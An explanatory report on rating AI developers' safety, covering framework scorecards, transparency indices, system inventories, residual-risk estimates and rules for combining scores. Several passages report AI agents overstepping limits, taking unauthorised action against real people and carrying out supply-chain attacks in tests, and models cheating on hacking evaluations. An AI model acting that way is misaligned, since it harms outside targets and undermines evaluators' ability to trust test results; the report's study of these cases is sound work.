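SaferAI supplied the structure and much of the evidence for the index's safety frameworks domain, but the institute's panel assigns the grades. SaferAI's own ratings are much more mechanical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

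The criteria fall into four dimensions, each making up a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that it has reached that limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

Each criterion gets a mark of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that never mentions the subject gets zero, and one that covers it moderately well with important gaps gets 50%. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers then average the marks, giving more weight to the criteria they think matter most. They also publish the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 marks, so a company can see the basis for any mark it disputes. The AI Safety Index doesn't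 explain its panel's grades in as much detail.

For a few criteria, the scorecards take the higher of two marks, which is the opposite of a minimum rule. For example, a company that does not commit to thorough evaluations of its own can still get full marks by commissioning them from outsiders. This makes sense when either method is enough, but it would not make sense for products, because one safe model does not make up for another that is unsafe.

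| Company | Overall score | Lowest of the four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% (analysis and evaluation) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% (analysis and evaluation) |
| G42 | 24% | 17% (identification) |
| Meta | 21% | 15% (governance) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% (governance) |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% (identification) |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% (identification) |
| xAI | 16% | 5% (treatment) |
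| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% (analysis and evaluation) |
| Magic | 11% | 8% (treatment) |
| Naver | 10% | 7% (identification; analysis and evaluation) |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% (analysis and evaluation) |

These scores come from the March 2026 version of the paper. They cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not the one that replaced it in February 2026. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so some of the scores may have changed.

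The scores are very low partly because the standard is deliberately ambitious. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 51%.

A minimum rule would erase fewer differences between companies here than in the AI Safety Index, because percentages are finer than letter grades. OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, whose strong marks for governance and safeguards currently offset a weaker treatment of acceptable risk. xAI, which scores 16% overall, would fall to joint last with Cohere because its framework describes threats fairly well but contains almost nothing on what the company will do about them. Averaging can therefore hide a serious weakness within a single document, even before any products are considered.

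The ratings deliberately exclude products. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on all of a company's public documents. Stelling and colleagues narrowed the scope because big companies publish more than small ones and because a report on one model may describe something the company did only once. They acknowledge that the narrower scope has drawbacks. A company may break its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. A company may also keep a promise that was inadequate to begin with, such as a danger threshold that earns marks even though it is too high to catch anything.

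Under SaferAI's method, a company can get a strong score despite having one bad system. The closest thing to a safeguard is the low marks it gives for vague wording, which penalise a company for leaving itself room to do as it likes. Larkfield would avoid that penalty because its rule exempting small models from the full safety review is clear, so its framework could score 90% while the homework helper still used Wren.

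### Scores for disclosure, and a scorecard that stopped

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much a company tells the public. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used 100 indicators to score 13 companies out of 100. Of these indicators, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources that went into a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. The average score was about 41. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for lowest with 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle.

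The scores are for companies, but most of the indicators assess a single model, the flagship. They cover, for example, whether the company discloses how much computing power it used to train "the model" and whether it evaluated "the model" for risks before release. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, the new edition puts more emphasis on the companies themselves, with indicators for areas such as whistleblower protection and how a company organises its staff. Some other indicators cover the main products built on the flagship and the safeguards in those products. Wren, as a separate model, would fall outside most of these.

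A transparency index measures disclosure rather than safety, so even if it covered every model, a developer with an unsafe model could still score highly. One indicator sensibly rewards a company for disclosing cases in which people misused its model, which means a company can gain a point by honestly reporting even a disastrous case. IBM's score of 95 is good evidence that outsiders can find out about its flagship model, but weak evidence that the model is safe.

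A minimum rule applied to individual indicators would be useless because every company, including IBM, would score zero. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. Grouping the indicators helps only a little. Stanford CRFM lists six companies, including Google and OpenAI, that scored zero on the group covering basic information about the model.

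Meta's ratings suggest that a company can write a better safety framework than its rival and still do less about safety. AI Lab Watch looked at safety practice more broadly than SaferAI does, and the two disagree about Meta. Stelling and colleagues quote AI Lab Watch's scores of 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta, but their own method puts Meta a point ahead. They attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments. Meta's framework is more explicit about how disasters might happen and how the company will monitor its models after release, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion.

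Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch on 15 September 2025 and no longer maintains it. Every flagship model in the 2026 AI Safety Index came out after that date, so a developer could have released a very unsafe model since then without its AI Lab Watch score falling.

The AI Safety Index still uses the project's list of companies' safety research as evidence for its existential safety grade, and SaferAI contributed to the index's frameworks domain. These overlaps mean the scorecards are not independent. Anthropic and OpenAI rank first and second in both the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two groups had gathered their evidence separately.

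## List the deployed systems and find the riskiest

None of the four scorecards starts from a list of every system a developer has in use. A rating that depends on the riskiest deployed system requires such a list, because raters can't account for a system they don't know about. Banks need similar inventories of their quantitative models.

### What belongs on the list

A rater can find most of a developer's deployed systems on public pages. The developer's price list and app menus show what it sells, and its retirement notices show which older models still run. Download sites and cloud companies' catalogues show where else people can get its models. The developer then has to confirm the list and add any systems outsiders can't see.

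Each entry should be a system, so one model may need several entries. Wren has the same weak safeguards in both apps, so one entry is enough for now. If Larkfield gave the homework helper a proper age check, Wren would need two entries with different scores. For each entry, the rater records the model version, who can use it, how many people do, which safeguards apply, the date of the last test, and whether Larkfield could still switch it off. Some answers will be "unknown", which shows where to test next.

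Older models belong on the list along with the flagships. They are easier to forget because they are weaker than their successors, but developers often keep them running for customers who have built products on them. Their filters may date from their release, while attackers keep finding new ways around them. Most are probably fairly harmless, but the developer's testers may have moved on to newer models without confirming this.

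A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, so open-weight models stay on the list even after the developer stops promoting them. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, found in 2026 that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The institute cautions that this result does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that closed models made in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the institute regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare before the same abilities become freely available without comparable safeguards.

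The rater can keep an old open model on the list but lower its risk score over time, because the model adds little danger once anyone can download a stronger one. A developer's worst open release therefore need not limit its rating forever.

Restricted-access models have few users, which keeps their exposure low, but developers restrict them because of what they can do. The Future of Life Institute describes how Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them, with some runs costing under $50. Access can also change quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, and the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days. The rater therefore has to date each inventory and update it when access changes or a new model appears.

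Models that only the developer's staff use are harder to classify. They are often the company's strongest, may run without the filters customers get, and work close to the company's own code and security systems. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that a rating of present risk should count them. A rating of products on sale can leave them out if the rater discloses the omission and lists them separately.

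Copies of a model given to outside testers can also cause trouble. During a routine test of hacking ability at the AI Security Institute, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software that the target relies on. The tester shares responsibility for such an accident, but raters should still count it when estimating the model's risk.

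Finally, a cloud company may sell access to Larkfield's models, and Larkfield may sell access to somebody else's. New York's new AI law puts its duties on whoever trains the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, license, host or build on other people's models are not "frontier developers" under the law. For a rating, it makes more sense to ask who controls the safeguards. If Larkfield put another company's open model in its own app, it would have chosen both the model and the filters, so the system should count towards Larkfield's grade. If a cloud company sold Heron without Larkfield's monitoring, that would be a separate system. It should count against Larkfield if Larkfield's licence allowed Heron to be sold that way.

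An official register of models would save raters some of this work. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) renews a 2023 proposal to make developers register their most advanced models before offering them in a country. Developers would disclose each model's size, computing power and training data, the tests they had run, and what they knew about its abilities and risks. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so a government could quickly halt its use by suspending the registration. But only the government would see the disclosures, so a private rater would still have to compile a list. Wren would probably not be in the register, because the proposal covers only the most advanced models. The paper leaves open whether a business that runs a model only for itself should have to check its registration.

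### What the law treats as one unit

Legislators facing the same choice between companies and models have mostly chosen both. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish one safety framework for all its frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The developer must also publish a report whenever it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, summarising the model's risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The framework describes how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial.

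New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version the governor signed in March closely tracks California's law. The act applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses nearly the same definitions and adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and reports, and assesses its internal controls, all of which could be done at Larkfield without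 examining Wren.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and signing it helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. It combines a company-wide framework with reports on models. One report may cover several models when readers could not understand the work on one model's risks without information about the others.

| Rules | Documents about the company | Documents about a model |
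|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A safety and security framework | A report before each covered model goes on the market, sometimes shared between models |
| California SB 53 | A framework; regular summaries of any assessed risk from internal use | A report for each new or substantially modified frontier model |
| New York RAISE Act | A framework; a disclosure statement | A report when the model comes out, or before |
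| Illinois SB 315 | A framework; a disclosure statement; a yearly audit from 2028; regular summaries of any assessed risk from internal use | A report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, with machine-readable risk summaries |

The Illinois disclosure statement must identify the company, its offices and, if it is privately held, anyone who owns 5% or more. This makes it more like a company registration than a list of models. None of the four sets of rules requires a developer to compare its deployed systems and name the riskiest.

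SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A model that only staff use is therefore not deployed under the law. The law still requires large developers to manage the risk from internal use and, by default, to send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months. A rater who adopted the law's definition but ignored these duties would overlook some of the most capable systems.

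Larkfield trained Wren with too little computing power for any of the three state laws to treat it as a frontier model. Even if Wren qualified, the harm it does to children one at a time would not be a "catastrophic risk". California and Illinois define that term as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Both states encourage developers to report serious incidents with smaller models but do not require it.

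The EU's AI Act could cover Wren more easily. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that the Act presumes high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and the number of users is one of its criteria. The paper adds that computing power is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are a proxy for risk. A rater who uses a compute threshold to decide which systems to examine depends on both proxies being good.

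Developers' own reports usually cover one model, as Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon does. Anthropic's February 2026 policy also provides for regular risk reports that cover all its deployed models together, which is closer to what a company rating needs. But the policy is about catastrophic risks, so these reports might include little about a homework helper.

### From inherent to residual risk

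Once the inventory is complete, the rater has to estimate each system's residual risk. For deliberate misuse, a simple model multiplies three numbers:

yearly chance of a disaster ≈ dangerous attempts per year × share that get past the safeguards × chance that an unblocked attempt causes a disaster

The number of attempts reflects exposure and the last factor reflects inherent risk. Strictly, the product is the expected number of disasters, but when the result is this small it is almost the same as the chance of one. With invented numbers, Larkfield's three systems come out at the risks given for them earlier:

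| System | Dangerous attempts per year | Share past the safeguards | Chance that an unblocked attempt causes a disaster | Yearly chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 200 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| Plover | 500 | 10% | 1 in 50,000 | 0.001 |
| Wren | 40,000 | 75% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 |

An unblocked attempt with Heron is a hundred times as dangerous as one with Wren. But Wren gets two hundred times as many attempts, and those attempts are fifteen times as likely to get past its safeguards. Wren is therefore thirty times as risky as Heron.

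The last factor is usually the least certain, because disasters are rare and nobody can study them by experiment. If the rater's estimate of it is ten times too low for Heron, Wren is still three times as risky. If the estimate for Wren is also ten times too high, Heron is riskier. A rater should test changes like these, and allow for differences in severity, before naming the riskiest system.

Identity checks can affect two numbers in this calculation, because they reduce the number of people who reach Heron and also stop some of those who try. The rater has to count each effect only once. If the 200 attempts are those that remain after the identity checks, the 5% should reflect only the filters and monitoring.

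The formula needs a small change for agents because they can do harm that no user asked for. The first factor becomes the number of tasks an agent carries out, and the second becomes the share of those tasks in which it does something dangerous that nobody stops. In simulations at the AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is evidence about the second factor, but the rate may be different in ordinary work.

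### A test with the safeguards off

The UK's newest hacking test provides some unusually clear evidence of inherent risk. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it over five months. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), a typical success took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

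The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but it may not always succeed. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve. Attackers could still do serious damage with such a model, and the cost would not stop many of them.

The institute tested a pre-release version of the model with its cyber safeguards switched off. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the summary of the technical report, warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as in public deployment. In the formula, the test is therefore evidence about an unblocked attempt, but not about how many attempts the safeguards would block or how many people would make them. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the model's cyber capability, which the institute says its results support, also measures inherent risk. A rater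 who entered it as the system's final score would give OpenAI no credit for any safeguards.

The result could overstate or understate even the inherent risk. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access, so a well-defended company might be harder to break into. But the AI Security Institute has shown that agents can do more when testers let them use more computing, and a determined attacker might allow more than the testers did.

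Estimating residual risk would require repeating the test through the product customers use, with people trying to get around its safeguards, and counting how often they succeed. The results with safeguards off still apply directly to some situations, such as staff running the model internally without filters or a thief using stolen weights. They would also apply to a future open-weight model with the same abilities.

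Two models can have nearly the same inherent risk while their developers handle them very differently. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, slightly ahead of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected users, while GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's flagship. Because the models are about equally capable, the difference in risk depends on factors the hacking tasks don't measure: how good OpenAI's safeguards were, how much damage Anthropic's selected users could do, and how well both companies protected the weights.

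### Why the scales do not match

A rater will rarely find the same kind of assessment for every system on the list. The available ones examine different things and report their results in different ways:

| Assessment | What it examines | Safeguards | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Usually one model, by its developer | Some tests with, some without | Levels that the developer has defined |
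| UK hacking test | One ability of one model | Off | Successful runs, time and cost |
| AILuminate | A chatbot's written answers | On, as supplied | Five grades, from Poor to Excellent |
| Common Sense Media | A product that children may use | On | Risk levels up to "Unacceptable" |

Developers' own risk levels aren't directly comparable. At OpenAI, "Critical" is the higher of two capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" mark the point at which a model without safeguards could do severe harm, which seems closer to OpenAI's lower threshold, "High". So a model that reaches a critical capability level at Google DeepMind might not be "Critical" at OpenAI.

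AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sends a chatbot thousands of prompts across twelve kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, and counts the unsafe answers. Most of its grades compare the chatbot with a reference system built from openly available models. A chatbot gets "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many unsafe answers as the reference system. "Excellent" instead requires fewer than one unsafe answer in a thousand. The prompts mostly resemble what ordinary users might type, so a high grade is weak evidence that the chatbot would resist an attacker who spends a week trying to get unsafe answers.

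GPT-6.2 Astra could be rated "Critical" for hacking and still get an excellent grade from AILuminate, because a model with dangerous abilities can behave well with ordinary users. Wren might deserve "Unacceptable" from Common Sense Media even if it is far below every developer's danger thresholds. Converting all of these results to marks out of 100 and picking the lowest would mean comparing a measure of ability with a measure of child safety.

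The rater should use each result to estimate the part of the formula it bears on. The UK test is evidence about unblocked attempts, and AILuminate is evidence about the share of ordinary dangerous requests that get through. Common Sense Media's reviews bear on how young people use the product and what safeguards they have. A system card can inform all three factors, though the developer wrote it. The rater then compares estimates of the same quantity. If no assessment covers one of the factors for a system, the rater gives that system's estimate a wider margin of error.

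### Why the worst score looks too bad

Every test result depends partly on luck. A model that gives unsafe answers to 20% of prompts will not give exactly 20 in every test of 100 prompts. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the random error, is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points. A rater who picks the lowest of several scores tends to pick a system that was unlucky, and the more systems there are, the unluckier the lowest one is likely to be.

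Suppose all of a developer's systems are equally safe and the errors in their scores are independent, follow a bell curve and have the same standard deviation. The average error of the worst score among n systems, in standard deviations, is then:

∫ x · n · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · φ(x) dx

Here φ is the bell curve, Φ(x) is the share of it that lies below x, and a larger x means a worse score. For two systems, a shortcut is to use the average gap between their errors, which is 2/√π, or 1.13 standard deviations. The worse score lies half that gap below the midpoint, so on average it is 0.56 standard deviations too low. The last column below shows the effect when every system deserves a score of 80 and the standard deviation is 5 points.

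| Number of equally safe systems | How much too bad the worst one looks | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 77.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 standard deviations | 74.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 standard deviations | 72.3 |

A developer with ten systems therefore scores almost five points lower than a developer with two, even though all twelve systems are equally safe. This penalty comes entirely from measurement error and would disappear with perfect tests. It is separate from the extra risk that more products bring.

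Random scoring error can also trigger a cap. If a cap applies to any developer with a system scoring below 40, and the error has a standard deviation of 5, a system that deserves 50 has a 2% chance of triggering the cap. For a developer with ten such systems, the chance that at least one does is 21%.

The problem is larger when the rater estimates the chance of a disaster directly, because those estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of three. If the standard error is that large, the system with the highest estimate among ten equally risky ones will typically look more than five times as risky as it is. That still does not explain why Wren looks thirty times as risky as the other two systems. If all three were equally risky, chance would typically make the highest estimate about six times the lowest.

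The simplest remedy is to retest the lowest-scoring system with new prompts and use only the second result. The first result is probably too low because it was the reason for choosing the system, and averaging the two would keep half of that error. In the example with ten systems, the retest should average about 80, while the average of both tests would be about 76. The rater should retest the lowest few systems, because the one that is actually the worst may have scored too high by chance the first time.

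Another remedy is to move each score towards the average by the share of the variance that comes from error. If the true scores of a developer's systems have a standard deviation of 10 and the measurement error has one of 5, error accounts for 25/(100 + 25), or a fifth, of the variance in the results. A system that scores 20 points below average should then move up by 4 points. The AI Security Institute has published HiBayES, a tool for this general kind of statistical modelling. The adjustment assumes that the systems are broadly alike, but Wren didn't go through the review that Heron did. Moving Wren's score towards Heron's would give it credit for safeguards it doesn't have, so Wren should be compared with other small models that had only a short check.

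A rater can also apply the cap only when a score is too low to attribute to chance. This protects developers from bad luck, but it also lets bad systems escape the cap unless the rater does more testing. If ten systems each deserve 40, keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at about 5% requires a cutoff 2.6 standard deviations below 40, at about 27. A system that truly deserves 30 would then escape the cap 72% of the time. With four times as many test prompts, the standard deviation would halve to 2.5 and the cutoff could rise to about 34, so the same system would escape only 8% of the time.

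A rater can do more testing without testing every system more. Optstop, another of the institute's tools, continues a test while the result is uncertain and stops once it is precise enough. A rater could similarly focus most of the extra testing on systems close to the cutoff, since a few more prompts will not change the verdict on a system that scores 90.

Repeating a test does not correct errors that recur every time. The AI Security Institute found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, and a model that cheats on the first test may well cheat on the second. If a test of Wren contains no questions that a thirteen-year-old would ask, running it ten times will produce a precise score that leaves out the main danger. The rater then needs a different test, such as talking to Wren for an evening as a child would.

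## Choose the rule that combines the scores

Retesting makes the worst system's score more reliable, but the rater still has to decide how much that score should count. In an invented example, two developers are scored from 0 to 100, with higher meaning safer. Developer A has 85 for process and 80, 75 and 20 for its three systems. Developer B has 60 for process and 60, 60 and 55 for its systems. Both developers' system scores average 58.3, so a rater who looked only at that average would think their systems equally safe.

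### Five rules for two developers

Let P be the process score, S the mean of the system scores, W the lowest system score, and H the lowest score among the systems that could cause serious harm. H may differ from W.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | A after withdrawing its worst system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (P + S) / 2 | 71.7 | 59.2 | 81.3 |
| Minimum | the lowest of P and all the system scores | 20 | 55 | 75 |
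| Geometric mean | √(P × W) | 41.2 | 57.4 | 79.8 |
| Cap tied to the worst system | the lower of (P + S) / 2 and W + 20 | 40 | 59.2 | 81.3 |
| Severity-triggered cap | the lower of (P + S) / 2 and H + 20; the average alone if no system could cause serious harm | 40 or 71.7 | 59.2 | 81.3 |

A leads under the average, and B leads under the next three rules. Under the last rule, the result depends on what A's worst product could do to people.

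The cap here moves with the worst system's score, so A loses another point for every point that system loses. The earlier cap on Larkfield stayed at 50 even when Wren got worse.

All five formulas include process, which makes sense if the rating is meant to judge a developer's management or whether to trust it with the next model. A rating of present risk would leave process out, and the two developers would then have the same average score.

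### What each rule rewards

Statisticians face the same choice when they rank countries by a composite indicator, a single number that combines measures as different as income and pollution. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) treats compensability as a fundamental issue. A rule is compensatory if a large enough advantage on one measure can offset a disadvantage on another.

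The average is fully compensatory, meaning that a gain on one score offsets a loss on another at a fixed rate. Process has half the weight and each system has a sixth, so one extra point on process makes up for a loss of three points on any system. A's worst system could fall from 20 to zero and A would still score 68.3, nine points ahead of B. The handbook points out that the weights in such a formula work as exchange rates, although people usually choose them to express importance. Someone who gives process half the weight because it seems as important as the products also accepts that 15 extra points for process make up for a product that scores 45 points lower.

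Adding scores also assumes that each one matters independently of the others. The handbook's counterexample is acidifying pollutants that together damaged plants far more than the sum of their separate effects. Safeguards can interact similarly. Monitoring would catch some of the people who get past Wren's filters, so having both weak filters and no monitoring is worse than the sum of the two faults.

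The next table shows how a ten-point change in one score affects each rating. The severity-triggered cap works like the ordinary cap if A's worst system could cause serious harm, and like the average otherwise.

| Rule | A's worst system improves from 20 to 30 | A's process improves from 85 to 95 | B's worst system slips from 55 to 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | +1.7 | +5.0 | −1.7 |
| Minimum | +10.0 | 0 | −10.0 |
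| Geometric mean | +9.3 | +2.4 | −5.5 |
| Cap tied to the worst system | +10.0 | 0 | −1.7 |

The average gives A more credit for improving its process than for improving its worst product. Under the minimum, only the worst product matters.

One argument for the minimum draws on Liebig's law of the minimum, which da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) cite in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*. Under this law, the nutrient in shortest supply limits a crop's growth. But a plant needs all its nutrients, while A's two good systems work well without the third. The law fits better with the steps in a company's process, because a test is of little use if nobody can act on the result.

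The handbook describes the geometric mean as an in-between solution. It compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 with one that scores 6 on all four measures. Both average 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Adding one point to a low score raises the first country's result by 19%, while adding one point to any score raises the second country's by only 4%. A country therefore has more reason to work on its weaknesses than it would under an average. For A, even a perfect process score of 100 would make up for only three points lost on its worst system.

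Unlike the average, the version in the table multiplies the scores and leaves out every system except the worst. Leaving out the other systems puts B ahead, so the choice of which systems to include can matter more than the choice of formula. The ordinary average of process and worst system is 52.5 for A and 57.5 for B, so B leads even without multiplication. If the rater instead took the geometric mean of all three systems and then combined it with process in the same way, A would lead by about 65 to 59.

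Da Silva Vieira and colleagues show that the average, the geometric mean and the minimum belong to one family. For two scores x and y with equal weight, it is:

((xʳ + yʳ) / 2)^(1/r)

Setting r to 1 gives the ordinary average. As r approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as r approaches negative infinity, it approaches the minimum. The rater can therefore choose how far a high score can make up for a low one. If the process score is 85 and the worst system's score is 20, offsetting a very small drop in the system's score takes a process gain (85/20)^(1−r) times as large. That multiple is 1 for the average, 4.25 for the geometric mean and about 18 when r is −1.

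A cap, by contrast, lowers only some developers' scores. B's ceiling is 75, well above its average, so B keeps its full average. A's score rises point for point with its worst system's score until that system reaches 58, where A's ceiling and average are both 78. Beyond that, each point the system gains adds only a sixth of a point to A's score.

A could also withdraw the system. Its two remaining systems average 77.5, so A's overall average would rise to 81.3 and its ceiling to 95. Its published score would roughly double, from 40 to 81.3. Under the plain average, A would gain less than ten points by doing so and might decide that the sales were worth more than the higher score.

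The 20-point allowance is a judgement. With no allowance, A would score 20, and with an allowance of 52 or more, the cap would not lower A's score. B stays ahead of A for any allowance below about 39. One way to choose the allowance is to decide the highest defensible score for a company that has a system at 20.

Some methods that rule out compensation still miss a bad product. The handbook describes approaches that count how many measures favour each country and ignore the size of the differences. Under such an approach, A would beat B because it scores higher on process, on its best system and on its second-best, and lower only on its worst. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues warn that such methods do not protect against a critical shortfall. Using the median system doesn't help either, because A's median would remain 75 even if its worst system fell to zero.

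The handbook uses Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, to argue that no perfect rule exists. It advises designers to explain their choice and test how much the results depend on it. In the ten-country example by da Silva Vieira and colleagues, most rules produced similar rankings, which differed mainly for countries with uneven scores. A rater will probably find the same with AI developers, so the choice of rule will matter most for companies like A.

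Mazziotta and Pareto (2022) propose publishing an interval that depends on how much the reader lets high scores offset low ones. If the interval ran from the minimum score to the average, A would get 20 to 72 and B 55 to 59. A school could tell from the wide interval that A's products differ a lot but not which one to avoid, and journalists would probably still want one number.

### How much one wrong score matters

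Suppose a faulty test gives B's weakest system 5 instead of 55. B's average falls from 59.2 to 50.8, which is unfair but bearable. B's score falls to 25 under the cap, 17.3 under the geometric mean and 5 under the minimum, so a retest is essential under any of these three rules.

Smaller errors can do less damage under a cap than under the minimum. If B's weakest system is mistakenly scored ten points too low, B's rating falls by ten points under the minimum but only 1.7 under the cap, because B's ceiling is still above its average. A's ceiling is not above its average, so an error in its worst score changes its rating by the same amount.

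A mistake in a developer's favour may be harder to catch, because people are unlikely to retest a system that looks fine. If testers wrongly gave A's worst system 70, A would score 80 under the cap instead of the correct 40.

The geometric mean is too sensitive to small errors when one score is near zero. With a process score of 85, a worst-system score of 1 gives a combined score of 9.2, and a worst-system score of 4 gives 18.4, so three points of measurement error can double the result. If the worst system scores zero, the combined score is also zero, whatever the process score.

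*The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how efficiently organisations use tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, has this problem. It rescales its measures so that the worst organisation on a measure can get zero, then replaces every zero with one billionth before taking the geometric mean. This avoids an error in the calculation but barely raises the final score. An organisation with perfect scores on two measures and the worst score on the third would get 0.001 out of 1. A safety rater who wants to use a geometric mean should score systems against fixed standards, so that the worst system in the group does not automatically get a zero.

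### Products that can do little harm

Suppose A's worst system invents names for paint colours on a hardware chain's website. Testers can make it swear in four conversations out of five, so it scores 20. The ordinary cap would leave A 19 points behind B because of a product that can embarrass the chain but is very unlikely to hurt anyone.

The paint system's score of 20 would be wrong if it measured residual risk, because the harm is so mild. But many tests, such as AILuminate, mainly count failures. The severity-triggered cap corrects for this because low scores on systems that could not seriously harm anyone don't trigger it, so A gets its average of 71.7. The paint system still pulls that average down from 81.3, so the rater may also want to give it less weight.

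The rater should assume that the safeguards fail when judging the possible harm, since a low score means they often do. If the paint system ran on a model as capable as Heron, someone who got past its filters could ask for help with a cyberattack. The cap should then apply, whatever the product's purpose.

A rating meant for schools and parents should count the death or serious injury of one person as serious harm. California's definition of a catastrophic risk would exempt Wren, even though its advice could contribute to a child's death.

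Applying the cap only to systems that could cause serious harm also reduces false alarms. In the earlier example, a developer with ten decent systems had a 21% chance of triggering a cap through bad luck. If only three of the ten could cause serious harm, that chance falls to about 7%.

One weakness is that a single yes-or-no judgement moves A's score by almost 32 points. The rater could soften this by letting a developer score up to 20 points above its worst system where someone could die, and up to 40 points above it where people could only lose money. In the second case A would score 60, about level with B. But the rater would then have more categories to defend, and developers would have more to dispute.

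### A safety limit on hospital stars

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US public health insurance programme Medicare, rates hospitals from one to five stars. The stars combine five groups of measures: mortality, safety of care, readmission, patient experience, and timely and effective care. Some hospitals got five stars even though their safety results were among the worst in the country.

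CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026), a presentation for hospitals, explains the agency's response. In the 2026 ratings, a hospital in the lowest quarter for safety of care can get at most four stars if it has scores on at least three safety measures. The cap lowered 15 of the 3,203 rated hospitals, about 0.5%, from five stars to four. Another 385 got five stars, so the cap affected about one in 27 of the hospitals that would otherwise have had five. TechTarget reported that CMS has since published the ratings with the cap in force.

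A stricter rule is due to replace the cap in 2027. Hospitals with two to five stars will automatically lose one if they score in the lowest quarter for safety (CMS, 2025). Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026* gives the agency's estimates from 2024 data for 2,847 hospitals. The cap would have lowered 14 ratings, while the automatic reduction would have lowered 459, or 16%. The details may still change, because the rules CMS proposed in July include another proposal on safety of care in the star ratings (CMS, *Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)*, 2026).

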